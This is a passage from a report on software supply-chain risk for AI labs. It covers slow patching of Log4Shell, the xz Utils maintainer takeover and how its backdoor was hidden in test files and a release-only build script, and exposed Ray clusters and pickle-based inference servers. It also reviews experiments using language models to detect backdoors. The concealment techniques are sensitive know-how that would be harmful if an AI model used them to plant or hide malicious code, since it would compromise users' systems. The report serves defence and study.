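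Those peaks are a poor measure of how many people were attacking. Three addresses on one network produced most of the Polish traffic that dominated 2023, and a single address accounted for the German surge in 2025. The monitored addresses were also unused, so they could not record a successful break-in. The attempts did become harder to filter out. At first about 72% contained the JNDI placeholder in plain text, but attackers increasingly disguised it. An organisation that blocked the original text in 2021 and never updated Log4j is therefore less protected than it may think.

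*BO Team Used Log4Shell to Breach a Russian Developer* (Reyes, 2026) describes how attackers used an unpatched copy of Log4j to take over a server at an unnamed Russian software developer. The security company Kaspersky investigated after the developer asked for help in June 2025. The attackers were already inside the network when they tried and failed to log in to vCenter, a VMware product that manages virtual machines. The vCenter server contained the unpatched copy, and Log4Shell gave them full control of the server. They then reached the systems that build the developer's software and the server that adds the digital signature customers use to check that an update is genuine. Kaspersky thought the attackers were probably preparing to attack those customers, but there is no report that they did.

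Antipov's *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (October 2026) reported another intrusion, through a five-year-old flaw identified in the article's tags as Log4Shell. The attacker reached servers holding 6.8 million documents and looked at what was there, though nobody had yet found signs of mass copying.

### Unfixed and uninstalled flaws

Log4Shell has had an official fix since December 2021, so every copy that is still vulnerable is one where nobody has installed it. Sonatype distinguishes this "corrosive risk", in which a fix exists but users keep installing the flawed version, from "unfixed risk", in which the maintainers never release one. It estimates that users could have avoided about 95% of the vulnerable components they download by choosing a safer version that was already available, and that only about 0.5% had no fix.

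These percentages describe open-source software in general, not Log4j. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* traces them to the company's earlier annual report, and Sonatype does not explain the other 4.5% in either place. An earlier edition had put the figure for Java downloads at 96%, but BetaNews' headline, *96 percent of known open source vulnerabilities can be easily avoided*, applied it to vulnerabilities instead of downloads. The difference is large. Zerouali and colleagues, who counted each vulnerability once, found no known fix for 42% of those in their JavaScript and Ruby data. Popular packages get most of the downloads and tend to have active maintainers, so counting downloads makes fixes look more common than counting vulnerabilities does.

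It is tempting to conclude that most delay is the user's own fault, and there is a good deal to support this. Veracode's wider research found that 79% of the time, developers never update a library after adding it to their code. Once a scan alerted them to a problem, they fixed half of the vulnerabilities within 89 days, which suggests that many earlier updates had been possible all along. Sonatype also found that the vulnerable share of Log4j downloads in 2025 ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 28% in China and 29% in India. The same releases were available in all four countries, so slow maintainers cannot easily explain the gap. (Sonatype assigned downloads to countries by internet address, however, and with so much traffic coming from cloud providers, some of these addresses may only show where a data centre is.)

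But Sonatype checks whether a safe version exists in the registry, not whether a particular user can install it. In the invented web framework example, Sonatype would call the flaw avoidable for the 27 days between the parser's release and the lab's installation, even though the lab spent 21 of those days waiting for other people and six on its own work.

Log4j was a transitive dependency of most of the packages Google found to be affected, so waits of this kind must have been common in early 2022. They are a poor excuse in 2026, when the remaining obstacle is more likely to be an abandoned library or an application that nobody has rebuilt with newer libraries. An owner who knows the old Log4j is there can often override it.

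Blame is harder to assign for copies bundled inside finished products, because the customer has to wait for the vendor to fix them. The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that embedded copies are hard to detect with common scanning methods. The Russian developer's vCenter server contained a bundled copy, but by 2025 the developer was responsible for leaving it unpatched.

Some updates break the programs that use them. Sonatype published figures for several other Java components that it considers avoidable risks:

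| Component and its use | What an attacker could do | Vulnerable share of 2025 downloads | Obstacle to updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, logging | Run code | About 13% | Often a transitive dependency |
| jdom2, reading XML files | Crash a program | 57.73% | None given |
| snappy, compression | Crash a program | 99.58% | Large data platforms keep to a version they have tested |
| commons-lang 2.6, general utilities | Crash a program | 99.88%, counted from July | The fix is in an incompatible newer generation |

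Sonatype acknowledges that many older systems using commons-lang "cannot practically migrate" because they would need a lot of code rewritten, yet it counts all 155 million vulnerable downloads as unnecessary. Moving from Log4j 1 to Log4j 2 is similarly difficult, which helps explain why a third of the applications in Veracode's sample had not moved. Jdom2 is a better example of neglect. Its fix came out in 2021 as a very small update, from 2.0.6 to 2.0.6.1, but people still downloaded the old version more than 371 million times in 2025.

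The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that when a flaw remains unrepaired, the original maintainers have usually already released a fix. It does not show that the final user is to blame, since anyone between the maintainers and the user may be causing the delay.

### What a well-resourced lab can take from this

None of these measurements report separately on AI labs, so they don't show how quickly OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind dealt with Log4j. Industry averages are a poor substitute because much of a lab's software is in languages other than Java, and a lab may have had little Log4j outside its data-processing tools and the products it buys.

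Money and staff clearly help. The organisations that the Board thought had responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had people ready to act. Veracode's wider research found two problems that a rich lab can do something about. Teams without enough resources took up to 13.7 times as long to fix half of their vulnerabilities, and developers who did not understand how a vulnerable library related to their application took more than seven months.

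Frequent releases also help, though less than one might expect. In Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), which covers software that the monitoring company's customers are running, services deployed daily had dependencies a median of 172 days behind the latest major version, compared with 295 days for services deployed less than once a month. Datadog did not publish a separate figure for Log4Shell.

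Even a high repair rate can leave a large lab exposed. If it runs 10,000 servers and containers and repairs 99.9% of them, ten are still vulnerable, and the attackers in Russia needed only one. A lab that constantly starts new containers also has many chances to reintroduce an old flaw. Sonatype recommends blocking known vulnerable versions in a company's internal package store and stopping any build that tries to use one. This would catch an old Log4j that arrives through the lab's own builds, but not one inside a vendor's product.

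Log4j was probably also an unusually favourable case, because the first fix came quickly, the flaw was publicised worldwide and governments told people to act. Few of a lab's other dependencies would get that much attention. The flaws in jdom2, snappy and commons-lang are less dangerous, so some of the delay is justified, but their download figures are a better guide to what happens when hardly anyone hears about a fix.

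## 2021 to 2024: the takeover of xz Utils

In 2018 Dominic Tarr, an unpaid JavaScript programmer, gave control of the package event-stream to a stranger who had emailed him offering to maintain it. Tarr no longer used the package, but it still had close to two million downloads a week. The new maintainer soon added a dependency containing code that tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app, and nobody noticed for more than two months. Reading the dependency's public repository would not have revealed the malicious code, which was only in the npm package.

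The attack on xz Utils was a maintainer takeover, in which an attacker gains legitimate authority over a project by winning over or pressuring the people who run it. Package hijacks, like those of Axios and TanStack in 2026, instead rely on a stolen account or a compromised build process. The xz takeover took much longer and had a far more valuable target. The xz program compresses files, and many other Linux programs use its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin, who had designed the file format with others in the 2000s, still maintained the software, unpaid and largely alone. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) suggests that xz was attractive because it had one developer and about ten active people in its chat channel, and because systemd, which starts and stops services on many Linux systems, depended on it.

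### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the takeover from public emails and code changes. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, a harmless file of text-editor settings. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, a safeguard against tampering. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published by the security company Kaspersky on Securelist, counts more than 500 patches from the account to several projects from early 2022 onwards.

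In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin, who had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches, was slow to accept another. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised and said that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar replied in June that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer.

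Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things had limited how much he could do. He added that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy but said that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over maintenance of one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

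It is hard to say how much the complaints mattered. Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan in his first reply to Ens, before the harshest emails arrived, and Jia Tan was doing useful work that nobody else had offered to do. Over the next 18 months or so, Jia Tan's authority grew in small steps:

| Date | What Jia Tan had gained |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's group on GitHub |
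| 30 November 2022 | Copies of bug reports emailed to the project |
| 30 December 2022 | The ability to change the public code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | The ability to publish releases |
| 20 March 2023 | Bug alerts from Google's automated testing service |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

Anyone who privately reported a flaw in xz after November 2022, as coordinated disclosure requires, would have been writing to the attacker, Jia Tan, as well as to Collin. The two maintainers later disagreed about how long the project's security policy should allow for handling a reported flaw. Collin thought 21 to 30 days was appropriate, but Jia Tan wanted to keep the customary 90.

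In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen submitted a change that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum function whenever a program started. Collin reworked it and Jia Tan merged it. The back door later used this feature to run before certain memory protections took effect. In July Jia Tan switched the feature off in Google's automated tests of xz, citing a technical conflict. Cox concedes that either change could be innocent on its own. Collin's commit-by-commit review on Tukaani, the project's website, dates the first commit that prepared for the back door to January 2024.

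Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day, almost 28 months after the first patch.

### Who was behind the accounts

Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan had created and signed both release archives that contained the back door. Andres Freund (2024), the Microsoft developer who discovered it, wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a break-in to Jia Tan's computer looked like the less likely explanation, because the Jia Tan account had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks.

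It is reasonable to infer that Kumar, Ens and Jansen belonged to the same operation, but this is not established. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the encryption keys for some of the accounts were created on the day of the accounts' first messages or a few days earlier. Users can replace such keys, so the accounts may be older than their keys.

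Securelist offers three explanations. A small team may have planned the whole campaign, one person may have run all the identities, or Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024. In the third case, the complaints of 2022 could be a coincidence. The malicious changes came outside the account's usual working hours, which might mean that a second person was using it or that the attacker was in a hurry.

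Attempts to name a country have been much weaker. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found that 676 of 690 changes by Jia Tan carried the time zone used in China and Singapore. Colomar suspected from the other 14 that Jia Tan worked for Israel, and highlighted two large changes from February 2024. Collin later explained that he had committed those two himself, in Jia Tan's name and by agreement. They carried the time zone used in Finland, where Collin lives.

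Bachmeyer (2024), replying in the same discussion, ignored the time zones and looked only at when the changes were made. About 85% were made between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC, and the weekly pattern did not fit Colomar's theory. Bachmeyer was not fully confident in this analysis either, and the mailing list's moderator pointed out that anyone can fake a time zone. In the weeks after the discovery, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept that nothing yet showed whether a state, a hacking group or a lone developer was responsible.

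### Where the back door was

Programmers can get the source code of xz from a public repository, which shows every change and who made it, or from a release archive. The archive is a single compressed file that Linux distributions usually download and build from. It normally contains build scripts that are not in the repository, so that users don't need the tools that generate them.

Jia Tan put most of the back door in the repository, disguised as test data. A compression library has to cope with damaged files, so its developers keep some for testing. These files can't be read as text, and according to the project's notes, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many were made by hand. Jia Tan added a few more files, with the malicious code compressed and scrambled inside.

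These files did nothing without a trigger, an altered copy of a standard build script that was only in the release archives. Cox's companion article, *The xz attack shell script* (2024), compares this copy with the original and calls the changes "fairly plausible". Jia Tan had raised the version number, updated the copyright year and added some lines that were hard to understand, which is normal for this kind of file.

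When a distribution built xz from the archive, the script found one of the test files, unscrambled the instructions inside and ran them. Those instructions first checked that the build was running on a suitable Linux machine and was for a Debian or RPM package, the two most common package formats. If so, they extracted the compiled back door from another test file and added it to liblzma. A developer who compiled xz separately to investigate a problem would therefore get a clean copy, which Freund thought was probably deliberate.

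The back door targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify OpenSSH's login service to tell systemd when it is ready, and the systemd library they add for this loaded liblzma. OpenSSH's developers had chosen neither dependency. Once inside the login service, the back door replaced a function that checks cryptographic signatures. An attacker with the right key could then run commands without logging in, while everyone else's logins still worked.

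### How Freund found it, and who had installed it

Freund, by his own account not a security researcher, was investigating performance on a machine running Debian's development version when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He also remembered odd errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the delay to liblzma and assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, before realising that the problem came from xz itself.

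He did not report it to the xz maintainers, because one of them seemed to be responsible. Instead he told Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributions on 28 March, and published his findings the next day.

Testers of Red Hat's distributions had started seeing one of the warning signs, Valgrind errors from liblzma, on 4 March. The automated check had worked, but the person explaining its results was the attacker, Jia Tan, who responded with a misleading fix, replaced the hidden files with corrected ones, and published version 5.6.1 on 9 March. The commit message said that the new test files would be easier to reproduce. Later that month Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other previously unknown accounts gave the Valgrind errors as a reason to hurry. When a Debian contributor objected to their approach, one of them asked for the update to go ahead without "a policy debate".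 Debian updated on 27 March.

The back door reached these systems before Freund's report:

| System | What it had received |
|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0 from 26 February, then 5.6.1 |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 from 5 March |
| Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta | A backdoored version |
| Arch and Gentoo | Affected releases, but their SSH service did not load liblzma |

These were mostly development versions, and few people run important servers on them. But Fedora 40 was close to its final release, and Ubuntu 24.04, a version with long-term support, was due in April. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 the same day Freund alerted Debian. If no one had found the back door for a few more weeks, it could have reached a very large number of servers.

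The attacker was also running out of time. On 5 March the systemd developers accepted a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma automatically, which would have cut the link to OpenSSH once distributions adopted it. The proposal had been public since 29 February, after hints in January. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the proposal made the attacker rush.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) measures the attack's reach by the number of Debian and Ubuntu packages that used xz Utils, nearly 30,000. So many machines have liblzma because so many packages use it, but the figure greatly overstates how many programs were at risk, because the back door activated only inside the SSH login service.

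Version 5.6.0 had been public for 33 days when Freund reported it. A lab that waited a week before installing new releases would not have avoided the backdoor, though one that ran only stable versions of Debian or Fedora would have. Unusually, users had to go back to an older version instead of installing a new one. Debian returned to 5.4.5 on 28 March, but even that version dated from Jia Tan's time as maintainer, because Collin had built his last release before the attack, 5.4.1, in January 2023.

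Collin therefore had to check more than two years of Jia Tan's work. In his review on Tukaani, he marked most of it "OK", sometimes with a complaint about style. GitHub had suspended both his and Jia Tan's accounts and reinstated his on 2 April. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the disclosure. He left the malicious test files in the repository's history because they are harmless without the trigger.

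### Would a code audit have caught it?

The answer depends on what the auditor looked at:

| Check | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Reading each change in the repository | New test files with plausible explanations |
| Verifying the release's signature | A valid signature from an authorised maintainer |
| Comparing the archive with the repository | Several extra build files, nearly all of them normal |
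| Comparing the altered script with its official original | Unexplained lines that searched the source files |
| Recording which files the build opened | The compiler step reading two test files |
| Measuring the finished SSH service | Slower logins and memory errors |

An audit of the repository alone would probably have missed the back door, because the trigger wasn't there and the test files looked like many others. Freund thought it suspicious that version 5.6.0 did not use those files in any test, but Collin later noted that the test script automatically picks up every file in their directory. A fully visible act of sabotage also got through. In late February Jia Tan put a stray full stop in a build file, which caused xz to be built as if a Linux security feature were unavailable. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the full stop.

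Jia Tan's record would have reassured an auditor too, because the account had a long history of good work and Collin had real reasons to want help. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) tries to address this by having language models look for warning signs such as irregular promotions of contributors and a lack of review. It found risks in a sample of 66 important Debian packages. Xz would have shown some of those signs, but so would many honest projects with one tired maintainer, and a lab cannot stop using all of them.

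Checks on the archive and the build look more promising. The altered script differed from a publicly available original, so a tool that compared the two would have found the extra lines. But release archives routinely differ from repositories, and distributions had no particular reason to investigate this file.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a tool called Foreman that avoids much of this noise. A user states which files each stage of a build may open, and Foreman warns if a stage opens anything else. For xz, the rule was that the compile stage should not read the test files. Foreman then flagged exactly the two files that contained the back door. The rule is sensible for almost any project and does not depend on how this attack worked. However, Foreman's creators knew where to look, and the demonstration does not show how many false alarms similar rules would cause across thousands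 of packages.

Since the attack, some distributions have stopped using the archives and build xz from the repository instead. Arch switched on 28 March 2024, and the small operating system Haiku did the same two days later. This removes the place where Jia Tan hid the trigger, but it can create a circular dependency. According to a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, building xz from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, whose own package requires xz. The commenter thought packagers could break the circle with considerable effort.

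### Experiments with AI and automated detection

In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) tested AI on the compiled library, where the back door is no longer disguised as test data. Their system compared version 5.6.0 of liblzma with the clean version 5.4.7 and found 79 functions that differed. A language model summarised each function and scored how sensitive its behaviour was, then used the five highest-scoring summaries to judge whether the update was malicious.

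GPT-5 correctly flagged the update. The smaller GPT-5 mini also ranked the malicious functions among its top five, but classified the update as harmless when it worked from its own summaries. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and GPT-5 may have learned about the xz attack from its training data.

The researchers also put ransomware, a remote-access program and attack software for a botnet into six open-source projects. GPT-5 mini, in its best configuration, caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its warnings were correct. The second figure is high partly because three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The model wrongly flagged roughly four of the 98 clean ones. At those rates, a lab that checked 1,000 real updates, one of which had a back door, could expect about 40 false alarms and a 64% chance of catching the back door.

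*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that had professional tools for analysing compiled programs but no source code. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a pass rate of 49%. It came second in a later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*. Such scores go out of date quickly, and newer models would probably do better on the xz library than GPT-5 mini did.

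*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on a different task, reviewing source code before a project accepts it. The models reviewed 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol at the top. Detection also depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's security tool lowered the detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it declined to report anything, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

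These results concern flaws in real code changes, not back doors disguised to get past a reviewer. Someone planting a back door can choose where to put it and test it against the same models first. They can also split it into pieces, as Jia Tan did. *PRWeaver* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and provides 208 working attacks for testing AI reviewers, each spread over several changes that look reasonable on their own.

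Another approach is to run the program and watch for strange behaviour. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool based on fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs. Lily raises an alarm if an input makes the new version call an unusual combination of operating system services and the old version does not react the same way. In ten-minute tests of 13 programs, Lily caught back doors in 90% of runs on individual changes, with false alarms in 0.2% of runs on clean code. For whole releases, the figures were 83% and 4.3%. Three of the back doors came from real attacks, and the researchers planted the rest for testing.

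Xz was not one of the programs, and Lily might well have missed its back door. The back door responded only to somebody with the attacker's cryptographic key, which random inputs would practically never reproduce. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge this kind of evasion but argue that code the tests cannot reach would show up in reports and attract attention. However, their own tests reached on average only about 32% of the code in ordinary changes, so one more unreached section might not stand out. Coverage was nearly complete with up-to-date test setups, which suggests the argument will strengthen as projects update theirs.

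They also recommend running such tests outside the project's control, because core maintainers can often skip the usual automated checks. The xz case supports this advice, since Jia Tan received the alerts from Google's testing service and had changed how it tested xz.

### What reproducible builds would have shown

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program. If a distribution's copy differs from an independent rebuild, somebody may have tampered with the build machine or with the file on its way to users. Jia Tan's second patch had helped with this safeguard, which would not have hindered the attack.

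The distributions' build machines followed the build instructions in the release archive. An independent rebuild from the same archive, with the same packaging settings, would have produced a matching copy with the same back door. The match would have ruled out a compromised build machine, but it would not have shown whether the source was safe.

The trigger was missing from the public repository, so a build from the repository would have differed from a build from the archive. Comparing the two could have exposed the attack, but only if someone had first removed the ordinary differences between the repository and the archive. Otherwise a mismatch would have been easy to dismiss.

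### Later attempts and leftover copies

Two weeks after Freund's announcement, the non-profit foundations OpenSSF and OpenJS warned that the xz takeover might not be an isolated case. OpenSSF works on open-source security, and OpenJS hosts JavaScript projects. OpenJS had received similar emails under different names, asking it to update one of its popular projects to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The senders wanted to become maintainers despite having had little to do with the project. OpenJS gave none of them access, and it noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects that it did not host.

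The warning described suspicious approaches, not successful attacks, and nobody showed that the same people were behind those approaches and the xz takeover. Pushy emails from strangers are also common in open source. The foundations advised maintainers to be wary of newcomers who press for authority. That advice is useful, but Jia Tan mostly let others apply the pressure.

Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* discusses the fear that AI will make such campaigns take much less work. Language models could write hundreds of useful patches for many projects at once, along with complaints tailored to each maintainer. This is a prediction, not a report of a known attack, but it is plausible because much of Jia Tan's two years of work was ordinary programming and correspondence.

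In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported finding about 35 container images on Docker Hub, a public image registry, that still contained the original back door. About a dozen were old Debian development images, and other people had built further images on top of them. Debian kept its images available as historical records and advised people to use current ones. The danger was small, because an attacker would need the secret key and a container running the SSH service, and few containers run it. But a lab that built on one of those images would have put the back door into its own containers more than a year after every affected distribution had removed it.

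## 2022 to 2026: flaws in the open-source software that runs AI models

Most of the flaws that have affected AI software are ordinary mistakes and design decisions, unlike the xz back door, which took more than two years of deliberate work. The best-documented case at a frontier lab began with a small edit to a database library in 2022.

### How ChatGPT users saw each other's data

In 2023 ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, an open-source database that holds data in memory, so they didn't have to query the main database for every request. The servers ran Python and connected to Redis through an open-source library called redis-py.

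OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that redis-py keeps a pool of open connections and reuses them. Each connection works like a pair of queues, with the program putting a request into one and taking the answer out of the other. If the program cancels a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stays in the connection, and the next request to use that connection gets it by mistake. Usually the leftover answer was the wrong kind of data, and the user got an error. But if the server cancelled one subscriber's request for billing details, and the next request on that connection was for another subscriber's billing details, the second subscriber could see the first one's details.

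At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI changed its own server and inadvertently caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. It later found that the bug might also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their cards. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached anyone else, because another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours.

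By then the bug had been public for three days. On 17 March a GitHub user had posted *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023), a report with a short script that cancels one request, asks Redis for the value stored under "bar" and gets back "foo". The report also suggested a fix of a few lines that would close the connection whenever the program cancels a request. Anyone who read it could have patched their own copy the same day.

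An engineer's blog, selfboot.cn (2023), traced the bug to a contributor's 2022 change to redis-py. Before the change, the library closed a connection after any kind of interruption. Afterwards it did so only for ordinary exceptions, which have not included cancellations since Python 3.8. When a request was cancelled, its connection therefore went back into the pool with the response to that request still unread.

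The repair took three releases. Version 4.5.3 came out within a week of the report, but it protected only batches of commands. Its test could not have caught the bug because it waited a second before cancelling a request, by which time the request had finished. On 24 March drago-balto could still reproduce the leak. Version 4.5.4 stopped it by shielding all commands from cancellation, but the contributor who had made the 2022 change objected that this could make programs lock up. Version 4.5.5 closed the connection instead, much as drago-balto had first proposed. Users of the older 4.4 line got their fix on 29 March, according to redis-py's *Releases*, 12 days after the report.

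OpenAI sent the maintainers a patch as soon as it had identified the bug. It said the bug was fixed and affected only the part of redis-py that works with clusters of Redis servers. But drago-balto's script also triggered the bug in the ordinary client, so OpenAI's own systems may have been safe while other people's were still exposed.

After the incident, OpenAI added a check that data returned from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check could have contained most of the damage however long the official fix took, and OpenAI could have written it at any time without waiting for the maintainers.

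### Ray and the flaw its makers called a feature

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines, which makes it popular for training and running models. The company Anyscale develops it and names OpenAI among its users. In August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox found that Ray accepted jobs without a password. Anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network could run any code on the cluster. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

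Anyscale fixed four other flaws that researchers had reported at about the same time, but not the lack of authentication. The company wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that this "is not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run the code people send it, so a person with access to the dashboard can already do everything an attacker would want. Users therefore have to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give people false confidence, but it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

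The argument is coherent, but it depends on users knowing that they have to restrict network access to Ray themselves. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, a March 2024 report from a company that sells protection for running software, found industry experts who had never heard of Ray's job-submission feature. It also noted that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. That setting removes one barrier that might have kept a cluster off the public internet, though it doesn't expose the cluster by itself.

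The disagreement also affected the warnings users received. The CVE catalogue marks such entries as "disputed" without deciding who is right, and many scanners skip them. Google's OSV database did not list the flaw when Oligo looked. A security team that relied on its scanner could have had an exposed cluster without being warned.

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, with signs of attack going back to 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The clusters also exposed database passwords and keys to Slack, Stripe, Hugging Face and OpenAI accounts, and some of the Hugging Face keys would have let an attacker overwrite a company's published models. Oligo suggested that the affected machines might be worth almost a billion dollars, which is an estimate of hardware value, not of losses. Anyscale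 said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*. Both accounts can be true, because a company would not report a hidden miner it hadn't noticed.

A new group was exploiting the same flaw in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who used Ray's own scheduler to install malware on every machine in a cluster. The attackers limited themselves to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and they shut down rival criminals' cryptocurrency miners. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the count doesn't show how many of the rest attackers had entered.

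Three days after that report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the login feature that Anyscale had promised. It arrived in version 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after the flaw entered the public catalogue. The feature was off by default, so VulnCheck published a second CVE entry for the default setting, with a score of 9.3. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on for clusters running on a single user's machine, and version 2.61 for all clusters.

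Anyscale had a practical reason to move slowly. With authentication on, a self-managed cluster won't start until its administrator has created a secret token and copied it to every machine, and a client without the token can't connect. Anyscale would have broken many working clusters if it had turned authentication on by default in 2023, but it could have offered the feature as an option much sooner.

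Later flaws also weakened the case for relying on network isolation alone, because attackers could exploit them through the browser of someone already inside the network. One allowed a malicious web page to run commands on the laptop of a developer running Ray locally. Ray tried to block browser requests by checking the label that browsers send to identify themselves, but Firefox and Safari let a web page change that label. The attacker also needed DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the attacker's site as part of the developer's own machine. Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw. Another, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), affected versions up to 2.53.0 and could let a web page delete jobs or shut down running services.

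OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) was still labeled disputed in August 2026. Anyscale has a respectable position on what counts as a vulnerability, but it eventually built what its critics wanted. A well-run lab had less to fear than most users because it could put its clusters behind a firewall from the first day, without waiting for Anyscale to change its position.

### One mistake in six inference servers

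Large models often run across several processes and graphics processors, which have to pass messages to each other. Several popular inference servers sent these messages with a library called ZeroMQ and packed them with pickle, Python's built-in way of turning an object into bytes. Unpacking a pickled message can run code contained in it, so if a server accepts messages over the network without checking who sent them, anyone who can reach the port can run code on the machine.

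In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reported this pattern in six projects. The pattern had spread partly because developers copied one another's code. For example, the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server includes code adapted from both projects.

| Project | Who runs it | Repair | Date of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with the safer JSON format | October 2024 |
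| vLLM | PyTorch project | Made a new engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a cryptographic check on messages | May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with another format | June 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | None by November 2025 | None |
| SGLang | PyTorch project | Incomplete by November 2025 | None |

Sharma reported in InfoWorld that Oligo told Meta about its flaw in September 2024, so Meta took roughly a month to fix it. The last full repair in the table came eight months after Meta's. During that time, anyone could study Meta's patch and look for the same mistake in other software.

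Copied code is harder to track than an ordinary dependency. If SGLang had installed the messaging code as a separate package, its maintainers would only have had to specify the fixed version, and a lab could have overridden the old version itself, as it could with Log4j. But a copied file has no version number of its own, and a tool that lists a program's packages won't show where the file came from, so somebody has to find and repair each copy by hand. The original patch may not fit a copy that has since changed, and the four complete repairs in the table are all different. The maintainers of vLLM avoided the problem by moving users to a new engine, but that would not have helped anyone who stayed on the old one.

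Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. An open port doesn't prove that the program behind it uses pickle, and Oligo reported no attacks. Oligo also listed xAI among the companies that had adopted SGLang, based on the project's own GitHub page. That is evidence that a frontier lab uses the software, but not that the lab's servers were exposed.

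### SGLang in 2026

Researchers kept finding similar flaws in SGLang. Several reported them to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to the people responsible for the software and publishes a notice if they don't reply.

| Notice published in 2026 | Flaw | Outcome according to CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| March | Three pickle flaws, two of them in network services | Fixed in version 0.5.10 |
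| April | A malicious model file could run code on the server | No response from the maintainers |
| 15 May | Three more flaws, at least one involving pickle | No response and no patch |
| 16 July | A pickle flaw in an optional backup system | No response and no patch |

The maintainers did repair some reported flaws, as the March cases show. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) records that CERT/CC reserved a CVE number for one of them on 23 February, published the entry on 12 March and updated it on 7 April. If that update reflected the fix, the repair took about six weeks at most.

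The silence before the May notice was longer. According to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the first report went to the maintainers on 10 March, 66 days before publication. That is more than the 45 days Anthropic's new policy will allow for its least urgent reports, but less than the customary 90.

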